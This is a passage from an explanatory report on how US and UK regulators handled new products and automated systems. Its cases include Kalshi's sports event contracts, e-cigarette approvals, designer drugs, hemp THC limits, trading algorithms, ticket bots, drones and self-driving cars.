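Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the special rule, told the Senate in 2010 that an exchange could easily build an event contract around the Super Bowl. She thought that such contracts "would be used solely for gambling" and that the CFTC should prevent them. In its 2026 proposal, however, the CFTC takes her speech as evidence that Congress knew sports contracts were possible and chose not to ban them outright.

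### From elections to the Super Bowl

In June 2023 Kalshi certified contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. The CFTC banned them that September, saying that they involved gaming and that many states outlaw betting on elections. Kalshi sued. In September 2024 a federal judge in Washington, Jia Cobb, ruled that an election is not a game and that the contracts did not involve illegal activity. An appeals court refused to suspend her ruling, and Kalshi opened trading on the presidential election about a month before the vote. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025.

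To win that case, Kalshi had argued that "gaming" meant contracts on games, and had cited the Super Bowl as an example. Kalshi began selling sports contracts in January 2025, a month after its rival Crypto.com. The CFTC did not ban them. The agency puts total trading on licensed prediction markets in 2025 at more than $25 billion. Kalshi's customers alone traded more than $1 billion on the day of the Super Bowl in February 2026.

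Investors valued Kalshi at $2 billion in June 2025 and $11 billion that December, before any appeals court had ruled on its sports contracts. In the same month, FanDuel and DraftKings, which had the most to lose from a rival that needed no state betting licence, opened prediction markets of their own.

Polymarket, Kalshi's main competitor, took a riskier route by opening in 2020 without a CFTC licence. In January 2022 it paid a $1.4 million penalty and agreed to block American customers. It kept growing abroad, with more than $3 billion of trading on the 2024 presidential election. The FBI searched its founder's home a week after the vote, but federal investigators closed their inquiries in July 2025 without bringing charges. Polymarket then paid $112 million for a small exchange that already had a licence, and began readmitting Americans later that year. That October, the owner of the New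 York Stock Exchange agreed to invest up to $2 billion at a valuation of about $8 billion. Polymarket had lost almost four years of legal access to American customers by operating without a licence, but the penalty and the purchase together came to less than 2 per cent of that valuation.

Customers also faced other risks. Licensed sportsbooks in most states must turn away anyone who is under 21 or has joined the state's self-exclusion list for problem gamblers. Kalshi accepts customers at 18, and federal law does not require it to check those lists. People who bet on news events can also lose to someone who already knows the news. In January 2026, shortly before American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an anonymous Polymarket customer bet that Maduro would lose power and made about $400,000.

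### Bets or swaps?

State regulators regard sports contracts as unlicensed gambling. In March 2025 New Jersey ordered Kalshi to stop selling them and to cancel existing bets. Kalshi sued, arguing that its contracts were swaps, a type of derivative that Congress placed under the CFTC's exclusive authority in 2010. If so, federal law would preempt the state's gambling laws.

On 6 April 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled two to one for Kalshi. Federal law defines a swap to include a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Writing for the majority in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Mary Jo Flaherty*, Judge David Porter (2026) reasoned that Kalshi's sports contracts qualified because the result of a game affects sponsors, advertisers and television networks. New Jersey argued that the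 case was about gambling, which states have long regulated. Porter described the subject more narrowly, as trading on federally licensed exchanges, and held that Congress had left states no room to regulate it. The ruling was preliminary, so Kalshi needed to show only a reasonable chance of winning.

Judge Jane Roth, dissenting, thought this definition would cover far too much. *A Swap By Any Other Name*, a commentary on the ruling, recounts her example of two neighbours who bet on their own ping-pong match. If a swap can be based on any event with a financial consequence, their bet is a swap, and they would be committing a felony by making it outside a licensed exchange. Porter called such examples far-fetched and noted that Congress had let regulators refine the definition.

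Other courts have ruled against Kalshi. A Nevada state court extended a ban on its sports contracts days before the Third Circuit ruled, according to O'Boyle (2026). On 28 August the Ninth Circuit, which covers Nevada, refused to protect Kalshi from the state's gambling laws. CBS News' *Court hands U.S. states a win* reports that the judges looked at the substance of the contracts and found that they were sports gambling, regardless of their form. The Supreme Court had taken much the same approach to Howey's orange groves. In September the Sixth Circuit also declined to shield Kalshi from regulators in Ohio and Tennessee.

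The CFTC has taken Kalshi's side. Under its June 2026 proposal, it would judge sports contracts against a list of factors instead of banning them as a class, but would treat contracts on games of pure chance as probably contrary to the public interest. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) describes two more measures the agency issued in October. One, effective on publication, excludes bets with licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap. This deals with part of Roth's objection, since otherwise every state-licensed bookmaker might be selling illegal swaps. The other, still a proposal, would write event contracts into the definition. Kalshi cited the CFTC's proposals when it asked the full Sixth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*. The attorneys general of 43 states and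 the District of Columbia asked the CFTC to withdraw the new definition, as *State Attorneys General Urge CFTC to Withdraw Swap Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports.

In late October the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. A day later, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two co-founders with felonies, according to *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (Vladeck, 2026). Vladeck, a law professor, counted three requests for the Supreme Court to settle the appeals courts' disagreement and expected it to step in, perhaps within its current term.

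ReadWrite's *Kalshi concedes circuit split but asks Supreme Court to wait* (2026) reported on 8 December that Kalshi acknowledged the appeals courts' disagreement but wanted the justices to wait until the CFTC finished its rule. Waiting would leave Kalshi free to keep selling sports contracts in New Jersey. A final rule could also strengthen its case, though by how much is uncertain. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, but Congress expressly gave the CFTC and the SEC power to further define swaps. The justices would have to decide whether that power extends to bets on football games.

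## E-cigarettes, designer drugs and hemp, 2007 to 2026

Congress loosened the default for futures contracts in 2000, long before anyone traded contracts on the Super Bowl. With e-cigarettes, designer drugs and intoxicating hemp products, lawmakers tightened the default after shops were already selling them, so they had to decide what to do about existing sellers and customers. Regulators largely avoided this problem with drones because the default required authorisation from the start.

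### A tobacco product without a rule

E-cigarettes, which heat a liquid containing nicotine into a vapour that the user inhales, entered the US market in 2007 (Cullen, Ambrose and colleagues, 2018, *Notes from the Field*). In April 2009 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stopped one of the importer NJOY's shipments because it considered the product an unapproved combination of a drug and a medical device. If the FDA was right, e-cigarettes were under an authorisation default, like any new drug.

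The FDA had used the same argument in 1987 against the Favor Smokeless Cigarette, a small tube of nicotine solution, and nobody challenged it in court. NJOY later did, arguing that its nicotine came from tobacco and that it sold e-cigarettes for "smoking pleasure", not as a treatment. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for NJOY in *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010).

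The judges relied on a Supreme Court decision from 2000 about ordinary cigarettes. The Court had reasoned that if cigarettes were drugs, the FDA would have to ban them, because it may approve only safe drugs and had found tobacco dangerous, and that Congress clearly did not intend a ban. The FDA argued that this decision covered only the kinds of tobacco on which Congress had passed laws, but the D.C. Circuit read it as covering anything made from tobacco and sold without medical claims.

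The FDA still had authority over tobacco products, which Congress had given it in June 2009. The judges treated that authority as a reason to let NJOY keep importing, since the agency could use it to limit any harm. But the 2009 law applied immediately only to cigarettes, loose tobacco and smokeless tobacco, and the FDA had to write a rule to extend it to anything else. That rule took effect on 8 August 2016, five years and eight months after the court's decision. Some states banned sales to minors from 2010, but at the federal level the gap lasted about nine years.

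### Approval for products already on sale

The 2016 rule required FDA approval for any e-cigarette that had not been on the market on 15 February 2007, which meant nearly all of them. A company had to show that its product would benefit public health overall, counting both smokers who would switch to it and teenagers who would take up nicotine because of it.

Taking e-cigarettes off the market at once would have shut thousands of small businesses and might have sent some customers back to cigarettes. The FDA therefore let products already on sale stay on the market while their makers applied for authorisation. It first set the application deadline for August 2018, then in 2017 moved it to August 2022. Paediatricians and health charities sued, and in 2019 a federal judge in Maryland ordered the agency to require applications by May 2020. The pandemic delayed this to 9 September 2020.

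By then companies had applied to sell about 6.5 million products, with each combination of flavour, nicotine strength and bottle size counted separately. One company had applied for about 4.5 million of these. The FDA resolved more than 90% of the applications within a year, mostly by rejecting those from small companies, but took longer to decide on the best-selling brands. It authorised its first e-cigarette, a tobacco-flavoured Vuse, in October 2021, and had authorised about 40 products by July 2025.

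The FDA took five years to resolve Juul's application. The company had launched its e-cigarette in June 2015, early enough to qualify for the grace period, and by 2018 it dominated the market. In June 2022 the FDA refused the application, citing gaps and contradictions in Juul's safety data, including data on chemicals that might leak from its pods. An appeals court paused the order the next day, and within two weeks the FDA suspended it. The agency withdrew the refusal in 2024 and authorised Juul's tobacco and menthol products in July 2025, by which time Juul had been on sale for ten years.

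The delay kept Juul in business, but the company still lost most of its value. Altria, the maker of Marlboro, paid $12.8 billion for 35 per cent of Juul in December 2018 and valued that stake at $250 million four years later. Juul also agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle claims by most US states, many of which accused it of marketing to teenagers.

### What happened to teenage vaping

The National Youth Tobacco Survey covers American school students and usually takes place in the first half of each year. The figures below are for high-school students who had vaped at least once in the previous 30 days.

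| Year | Share who vaped | Federal action that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011 | 1.5% | |
| 2012 | 2.8% | |
| 2013 | 4.5% | |
| 2014 | 13.4% | FDA proposes its rule |
| 2015 | 16.0% | |
| 2016 | 11.3% | Rule takes effect in August |
| 2017 | 11.7% | FDA postpones applications to 2022 |
| 2018 | 20.8% | |
| 2019 | 27.5% | Court orders earlier deadline; Congress raises the tobacco age to 21 |
| 2020 | 19.6% | Applications due in September |
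| 2021 | 11.3% | First authorisation in October |
| 2022 | 14.1% | Congress extends the law to synthetic nicotine |
| 2023 | 10.0% | |
| 2024 | 7.8% | |
| 2025 | 7.1% | FDA authorises Juul |

E-cigarettes were already the most common tobacco product among pupils in 2014, according to *Tobacco Use Among Middle and High School Students* (Arrazola, Singh and colleagues, 2015). The steepest rise came after the FDA postponed the deadline for companies to apply, which was originally August 2018. A few months before that date, a survey found that one high-school student in five was vaping (Gentzke, Creamer and colleagues, 2019, *Vital Signs*). Keeping the original deadline might have limited the 2019 peak, but it would probably have come too late to prevent the 2018 jump.

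The approval system also probably didn't cause most of the later fall. The share dropped by almost eight percentage points between the 2019 and 2020 surveys, before the application deadline. During those months Juul withdrew its fruit and mint flavours, Congress raised the minimum age, and an outbreak of lung injuries, mostly linked to illicit cannabis vapes, frightened users. The 2021 figure is not comparable with the others because many pupils answered at home during the pandemic.

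Teenagers who kept vaping mostly moved to products the FDA had not approved. Park-Lee, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Notes from the Field*, report that disposable e-cigarettes were the usual device of 2.4 per cent of high-school vapers in 2019 and 26.5 per cent in 2020. In January 2020 the FDA had made flavoured cartridges its enforcement priority and largely left flavoured disposables alone. One disposable brand, Puff Bar, then switched to laboratory-made nicotine, because the law covered only products "made or derived from tobacco". Congress extended the law to cover such nicotine about a year later.

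*E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Seaman Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026) found that in 2025 nearly two-thirds of pupils who vaped had used Geek Bar, a Chinese disposable brand without FDA approval. Only 16 per cent had used Vuse, which had some approved products. The survey found that 5.2 per cent of all pupils, including those in middle school, vaped, compared with 13.1 per cent in 2020. Only 36 per cent of the schools approached took part in 2025, so the exact level is uncertain, but the decline had continued for several years.

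The approval system therefore worked best on companies that wanted to stay legal. An American manufacturer with shareholders had to spend heavily on studies and stop selling if its application failed. A foreign supplier could ship a new flavour without applying, and the FDA had to find the product at the border or in a corner shop. Strict decisions also had a drawback for adult smokers, because e-cigarettes help some of them quit. ABC News' *How parents can talk to their kids about vaping* (2026) reports that the agency had authorised some flavoured products by June 2026.

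### One molecule ahead of the law

The makers of designer drugs never meant to apply for approval, so a long approval process worried them less. Most drug laws list banned substances by their chemical structure. A chemist can add or move a few atoms in a banned drug to make a substance that has a similar effect but is not on the list. British shops and websites sold such substances as "legal highs", often labelled "plant food" or "not for human consumption" to avoid the laws on food and medicines.

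Mephedrone, a stimulant, became popular in Britain in 2009. The government banned it in April 2010, along with a family of related molecules, by describing the structure they shared. Within weeks sellers were offering naphyrone, a stimulant the description didn't cover, and the government banned that in July. From 2011 ministers could also ban a substance for a year while their scientific advisers studied it. This shortened the delay before each ban, but the government still had to identify a drug before banning it. Europe's drug-monitoring agency counted 24 new substances in 2009 and 101 in 2014.

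The bans also gave sellers a reason to replace their best products with newer molecules that users and doctors knew even less about. Later versions of synthetic cannabinoids, the drugs sold as Spice, were often much stronger than the ones they replaced.

Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act reversed the default on 26 May 2016. It became a crime to produce, import or supply any substance that affects a person's mental functioning by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, if the supplier knows or should know that someone is likely to take it for that effect. The maximum sentence is seven years. The Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines, and drugs that were already illegal stay under the older law. Possession for personal use remained legal outside prisons.

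Prosecutors no longer had to show that a molecule was on a list, but they had to prove that it was psychoactive. The government's drug advisers had warned in 2015 that this would be difficult for substances nobody had tested on people, and that the definition was broad enough to cover harmless products. The exemptions also caused problems. In August 2017, two trials over nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, collapsed after argument about whether it was an exempt medicine. The Court of Appeal ruled that October that gas sold for recreation was not exempt.

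### What the British ban achieved

The Home Office reported in its November 2018 review of the Act that open sales had almost disappeared and more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling the drugs. In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, the share of people aged 16 to 24 who had taken a new psychoactive substance in the past year fell from 2.6 per cent in 2015–16 to 1.2 per cent in 2016–17, and stayed there the following year. The timing suggests that closing the shops helped reduce use, since the figure had barely changed the year before the fall.

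But the survey covers households, so it misses prisoners and people sleeping rough, who were among the heaviest users of Spice. The review found that street dealers had taken over much of the supply and that use remained a serious problem in both groups. About 9 per cent of young adults still used nitrous oxide, which the survey counts separately. In 2023 the government went back to the older method for this gas by adding it to the list of controlled drugs, which made possession a crime.

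There is little sign that the Act reduced deaths for long. In England and Wales, deaths involving new psychoactive substances fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, but rose to 125 in 2018, after the period the review covered. While deaths were falling in England and Wales, they rose in Scotland, mainly because of sedatives such as etizolam sold as fake Valium. The Act probably did reduce casual use by people who would buy a drug from a shop but not from a dealer.

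Banning substances one at a time leaves harmless products alone, but the public bears the risk from each new drug until officials ban it. A blanket ban removes that delay, but it can cover products that nobody meant to ban, and it keeps a useful new substance illegal until the government exempts it. An approval process can in principle solve this last problem, and New Zealand tried one. From 2013 the country let sellers offer a psychoactive product if they could prove that it carried a low risk, and it temporarily approved several dozen products already on sale. After public protests about the shops selling them, Parliament cancelled every temporary approval in May 2014 and barred applicants from using evidence from animal tests to support an application. The regulator approved nothing over the following decade, so the approval system became a ban in practice.

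### The 0.3 per cent rule

Many intoxicating products already met Congress's definition of hemp, so American hemp companies did not need to invent a new molecule. Hemp and marijuana are the same species of plant. In 2018 Congress removed hemp from the list of controlled drugs so that farmers could grow it, and defined it as cannabis containing no more than 0.3 per cent, by dry weight, of delta-9 THC, the main compound that makes people high. The Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp* (2025) explains how this definition allowed products containing other intoxicating compounds, such as delta-8 THC, which the plant makes in small amounts and chemists can produce from other hemp compounds.

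Producers could meet the limit in two other ways. They could sell hemp flower rich in THCA, a compound that turns into THC when the flower is lit. And because the limit was a percentage of weight, they could put more THC in a heavier product. A four-gram gummy could legally hold 12 milligrams of delta-9 THC, more than the 5 or 10 milligrams in many gummies from licensed marijuana shops.

In Biber and colleagues' terms, this was an Exemption. The Drug Enforcement Administration tried to close part of it without waiting for Congress, arguing that hemp could include only compounds found in the plant, which would have excluded the synthetic compound THCO. One federal appeals court had already held that delta-8 THC counted as hemp, and another then held that THCO did too. Gas stations and convenience stores sold the products, often with fewer safeguards than licensed marijuana shops.

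Congress narrowed the definition of hemp on 12 November 2025, in the law that ended a government shutdown. The 0.3 per cent limit now applies to all forms of THC combined, including THCA. Each container of a finished product may hold no more than 0.4 milligrams in total of THC and compounds with similar effects. The gummy with 12 milligrams would contain 30 times that limit. The law also excludes compounds that the cannabis plant cannot make, and compounds that it can make but that a manufacturer produced outside the plant.

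The new definition was supposed to take effect a year later, but only part of it did. In September 2026 Congress postponed most of the changes to 11 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026). The exclusion of compounds the plant cannot make took effect on 12 November as planned (NORML, *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect*, 2026). This exclusion covers THCO, but most delta-8 products, THCA flower and THC drinks remained legal as hemp under federal law for another month. Some states began their own bans sooner (Morris, *Some states get a head start on upcoming federal hemp ban*, 2026).

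The new law bans a class of products by their effects, as Britain did, but still depends on lists. Congress gave the FDA 90 days to publish lists of the compounds known to occur in the plant and those with effects like THC. By late September 2026, more than seven months after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service could not find the lists. Without them, a shopkeeper may struggle to tell whether an unfamiliar compound counts towards the limit. Some oils made from CBD, which does not intoxicate, also exceed the limit because they contain traces of THC. Enforcement is also uncertain because the Justice Department has long lacked the resources to prosecute every marijuana offence.

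Seven years of legal sales had also created an industry with a lot to lose. Reed (2026), in *THC ban takes effect in days*, quotes a hemp trade group's estimate that the limits would eliminate 95 per cent of products containing hemp compounds, more than $30 billion in revenue and 200,000 jobs. The estimate is the industry's own, but it helps explain the late attempts to change the law. Hasse (2026) points out in *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban* that government funding was due to run out on the postponed date. This gave the industry's allies a spending bill to which they could add protections for hemp products.

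In November the White House asked Congress to use that bill to keep certain hemp products legal, while 14 Republican senators urged President Trump to let the ban proceed (Angell, *White House Asks Congress To Keep Hemp Products Legal*, 2026). A separate bipartisan bill would raise the THC limit for hemp to 1 per cent but require buyers to be at least 21, make companies pay for independent testing and ban smokable flower. Senators were still revising their proposals on 4 December, with a week left (Marijuana Moment, *Bipartisan Senators Revise Hemp Bill With New Regulations*, 2026).

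## Trading programs, ticket bots, drones and driverless cars, 1999 to 2026

A law on e-cigarettes or hemp gummies can target the people who make and sell them. Responsibility is harder to assign for a program that sends a thousand share orders a second, or a car with nobody at the wheel, because no person chooses each action. Lawmakers and courts have sometimes held the user responsible, sometimes the company behind the machine, and sometimes an intermediary the machine must go through.

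### Share orders that nobody checked

Only a registered broker or dealer can join an American stock exchange. Everyone else has to trade through a broker, whose identification code goes on each order. In the 2000s, trading firms increasingly used algorithms that profited from price differences lasting a fraction of a second, and brokers' checks slowed their orders. Some brokers let customers use the code, which the SEC (2010) called a "special pass", to send orders straight to the exchange. Traders called this naked access if nobody screened the orders on the way.

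By one estimate, naked access accounted for 38 per cent of daily trading in American shares in 2009, according to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). Other estimates were as low as 10 per cent. The release illustrates the danger with a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Smaller accidents had already happened, including a burst of mistaken orders from one firm in September 2008 that briefly cut Google's share price by as much as 93 per cent.

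Brokers were already legally responsible for all trading under their codes, but there was a gap in supervision. Although exchanges had their own rules and guidance, no uniform standard made a broker check orders before they reached the market, and some brokers simply relied on customers' assurances that they had suitable controls.

The SEC proposed the Market Access Rule in January 2010 and adopted it that November. In between, on 6 May, share prices fell by more than 5 per cent within minutes and then recovered. The SEC cited the crash as an example of how fast an error could spread, but did not blame naked access for it.

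The rule requires the broker to apply automatic checks before an order reaches the exchange. These must reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that appears mistaken because of its price, size or repetition. The broker must keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control". It may hand some of the regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows more about the final client, but the broker remains responsible for the whole system. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

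Most brokers supported the aim, including Wedbush Securities, which told the SEC that applying filters to every order would remove the speed advantage of skipping them. Before the rule, a broker that filtered every order risked losing its fastest customers to brokers that didn't. In 2014 Wedbush itself admitted violating the rule by letting thousands of largely anonymous traders, many of them overseas, send orders without adequate checks, and it paid $2.44 million.

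### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The SEC first enforced the rule in a case about a broker's own software. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, switched on new code in the system that sent its orders to exchanges. Knight had installed the code incorrectly, and it triggered an old, defective function. The function did not detect when an order had been filled, so the system kept sending more. The SEC (2013) found that in 45 minutes the system sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. Knight traded 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million.

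Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails pointing to an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had limits on its total financial exposure, but had not connected them to the account where the unwanted shares were piling up. It also did not compare the orders leaving the system with those that had gone in, a check that would have caught the fault almost at once.

Knight paid a $12 million penalty in October 2013, a small fraction of its trading loss. By then investors had rescued the company and a rival had taken it over. The rule had been in force for a year when the accident happened and did not prevent it, but it made the case simple to bring. The SEC only had to show that Knight's controls were inadequate. It did not have to prove that anyone intended harm or identify the programmer at fault.

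### From auction listings to concert tickets

Websites also had to deal with automated visitors, and at first courts relied on much older law. Bidder's Edge, founded in 1997, ran a site where people could compare listings from many online auctions. Its software visited eBay about 100,000 times a day to copy listings. After the two companies failed to agree on a licence, eBay blocked the software's internet addresses. Bidder's Edge switched to other addresses, and eBay sued in December 1999.

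In May 2000, in *eBay, Inc. v. Bidder's Edge, Inc.*, federal judge Ronald Whyte in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop sending automated queries to eBay without written permission. He relied on trespass to chattels, an old tort covering interference with another person's movable property, in this case eBay's computers. The queries made up less than 2 per cent of eBay's traffic, and the law firm Hogan Lovells notes that eBay did not claim physical damage and had no evidence of lost customers. Whyte was concerned that if he allowed Bidder's Edge to continue, other companies would copy it and together they could slow the site down.

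The order gave eBay a kind of authorisation default for its own website. Critics warned that other sites could use the same argument to shut out programs that shop on a person's behalf, and AI shopping agents later caused a similar dispute. But in a 2003 case about unwanted emails to Intel's staff, California's Supreme Court ruled that this kind of trespass required actual damage to a computer or its performance. That made the eBay ruling much less useful to website owners in the state.

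Ticket bots did more obvious harm. These programs buy tickets faster than a person can and use many accounts to get around per-customer limits. Wiseguy Tickets used them from 2002 and bought more than a million tickets before prosecutors charged its owners with fraud and hacking in 2010. Some states passed laws against ticket bots, but Congress did not pass the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act until December 2016, about 14 years after Wiseguy started.

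The Act bans getting around the technical measures that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits. It also bans anyone from selling tickets obtained that way if they took part or should have known. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces the Act alongside the states.

The FTC brought the first cases more than four years later, in January 2021. It accused three New York brokers of using software, hundreds of false Ticketmaster accounts and disguised internet addresses to buy more than 150,000 tickets. They accepted penalties of more than $31 million, but had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. The FTC brought no other case under the Act until President Trump ordered tougher enforcement in March 2025, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia firm faces FTC fine for reselling tickets to Megan Moroney, Metallica*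 (2026) reports.

One broker, Key Investment Group, had been under investigation since December 2023. According to Pollstar (2025), the company says the FTC sent it a draft complaint within minutes of Trump's order. The FTC sued that August, accusing the company of, among other things, using 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert that had a six-ticket limit.

Key Investment Group replied that it did not use bots, so a law against bots could not apply to it. In April 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected this argument in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC*. The word "bot" appears in the Act's nickname but not in the relevant text, which applies to "any person" who gets round the controls. The court also held that the law's reach did not depend on how strictly Ticketmaster enforced its own limits. The ruling only allows the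 case to go ahead, but it shows the advantage of defining an offence by what someone does, because a broker can't escape this law by changing tools.

Another broker, Elite Events, hired hundreds of people, many of them abroad, to buy tickets through false accounts. Its owners boasted about the business in a television documentary. They settled in July 2026 for a penalty of $10.7 million but had to pay only $300,000 of it, according to the FTC. The Act sets large fines, but a small broker can often pay only a fraction of them.

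### Suing the ticket seller

In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued much richer defendants, Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation. They alleged that the companies let brokers exceed Ticketmaster's ticket limits and supplied them with software to manage the tickets they resold. Ticketmaster charges a fee when it first sells a ticket and another when a broker resells the ticket on its site.

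Ticketmaster argued that it enforced its limits and was not liable for what brokers did. A judge refused to dismiss the case in September 2026 (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). According to Houghton's *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (2026), the resale fees at issue totalled $3.7 billion between 2019 and 2024. In November the FTC asked the judge to strike out 10 of Ticketmaster's 12 defences. The FTC wants the trial to start in April 2028 and Live Nation wants October, so a verdict is unlikely within 11 years of the Act passing.

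### Two rules for the same drone

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long left model aircraft alone, and its 1981 guidance asking hobbyists to stay below 400 feet and away from spectators was voluntary. In February 2007 it announced that this guidance did not cover businesses, which needed its approval to fly, but it had no practical way of approving small commercial drones. A teenager could therefore film a house from the air for fun, but an estate agent who made the same flight to help sell the house was breaking FAA policy.

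Raphael Pirker, a Swiss drone pilot, challenged that policy. In October 2011 he flew a small foam drone around the University of Virginia to film it for an advertising agency, and the FAA fined him $10,000 for flying recklessly. Pirker argued that the rules for aircraft did not apply to a model. In March 2014 an administrative judge agreed, remarking that the FAA's definition of an aircraft would include a paper aeroplane. The judge also held that the 2007 announcement was not binding, because the FAA had skipped the public consultation that a formal rule requires.

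The FAA appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), and the appeal suspended the decision. In November the board ruled that an aircraft is any device used for flight, with or without a pilot on board. Pirker settled for $1,100 two months later without admitting fault. In Biber and colleagues' terms, he had attempted an End-run around the authorisation default, and for eight months it was unclear whether he had succeeded.

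In 2012, Congress told the FAA to allow commercial drones into the national airspace by September 2015 and let it grant exemptions until then. The FAA granted the first six to film and television companies in September 2014. Each applicant had to describe its aircraft and safety procedures, and its drone pilots needed a licence for crewed aircraft. The FAA had granted more than 5,000 exemptions by the time its general rule took effect in August 2016. After that, anyone 16 or older who passed a written test could fly a drone under 55 pounds for business, as long as they kept it low, within sight and in daylight.

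Businesses had waited nine and a half years since the 2007 announcement. In March 2015 Amazon told a Senate committee that the FAA had taken so long to approve one of the company's test drones that the model was already obsolete. Amazon had been testing drones abroad in the meantime. The delay also kept businesses from using drones for simple, fairly safe jobs such as photographing roofs.

Hobby drones had the opposite problem, because the 2012 law barred the FAA from making new rules for model aircraft just before cheap camera drones became popular. Pilots of crewed aircraft reported 238 drone sightings in 2014 and more than 650 in roughly the first seven months of 2015. That December the FAA began requiring hobbyists to register their drones, but a court struck down the requirement in 2017 because it violated the 2012 law. Congress restored registration later that year and lifted the ban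 on hobby rules in 2018. The 2012 law had treated drones differently depending on why people flew them, which has little to do with how dangerous a flight is.

### Uber's cars without permits

Self-driving cars started under a permissive default. When Google began testing them on Californian roads in 2009, with an employee ready to take over, no state law mentioned such cars. Google then lobbied for laws that would explicitly allow them. Nevada passed the first in 2011, and California followed in 2012. From September 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required a $150 permit for testing. Companies had to report crashes and how often a human needed to take over.

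By December 2016, 20 companies had permits. Uber did not, but on 14 December it began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco. It argued that the cars were not legally autonomous, and so needed no permit, because an employee had to watch the road at all times. The DMV ordered Uber to stop the same day, but Uber refused. A video showed one of the cars running a red light. A week after the launch, the state cancelled the registrations of all 16 cars. Uber sent them by lorry to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, had publicly invited the company.

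Uber's usual strategy failed because it depended on many customers complaining, and a week-old service with 16 cars had almost no customers. The state also did not have to catch individual drivers, because it could make the whole fleet illegal by cancelling the cars' registrations. Uber applied for a California permit and got one in March 2017.

Arizona required no such permit. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a junction. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking for whenever Uber's software was driving. The employee behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone.

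The NTSB mainly blamed Vasquez's inattention, and also criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Uber gave up its self-driving division in 2020.

A California permit would not necessarily have saved Herzberg. Uber already held one when she died, and the permit did not test whether the software could recognise a pedestrian. Arizona's openness mattered more because Uber could run many cars there with little reporting, so officials had few chances to notice problems before someone died.

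### Permits that California could take away

California requires separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a human driver, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. Companies also need permission from the state's utilities commission to charge for rides. In October 2018, Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, received the first permit to test without a driver. In August 2023, the commission let Waymo and Cruise, which General Motors owned, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

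Cruise kept that permission for less than three months. On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had not shown officials footage of the dragging at their first meeting after the crash. Cruise disputed this, but it later admitted giving federal investigators a false report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

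Like Waymo, Cruise had asked for permission first, but its permits did not protect it once officials stopped trusting it. Waymo kept expanding. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the difference is large. The analysis is much weaker evidence about deaths, because American drivers have a little over one fatal accident per 100 million miles and so would have had only about three over that distance.

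Injury counts also leave out some of the behaviour that worries officials. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets, where it gives more than half a million rides a week. The state restricted the risky part of the service without closing the rest.

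Traffic law took longer to adapt. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026, police in the state have been able to send a notice of the violation to the manufacturer, which must forward it to the DMV. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 goes further. When an approved car is driving itself, a licensed company will be responsible for how it drives, and the person in the driver's seat will be immune from prosecution for most driving offences.

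### Tesla and the human driver

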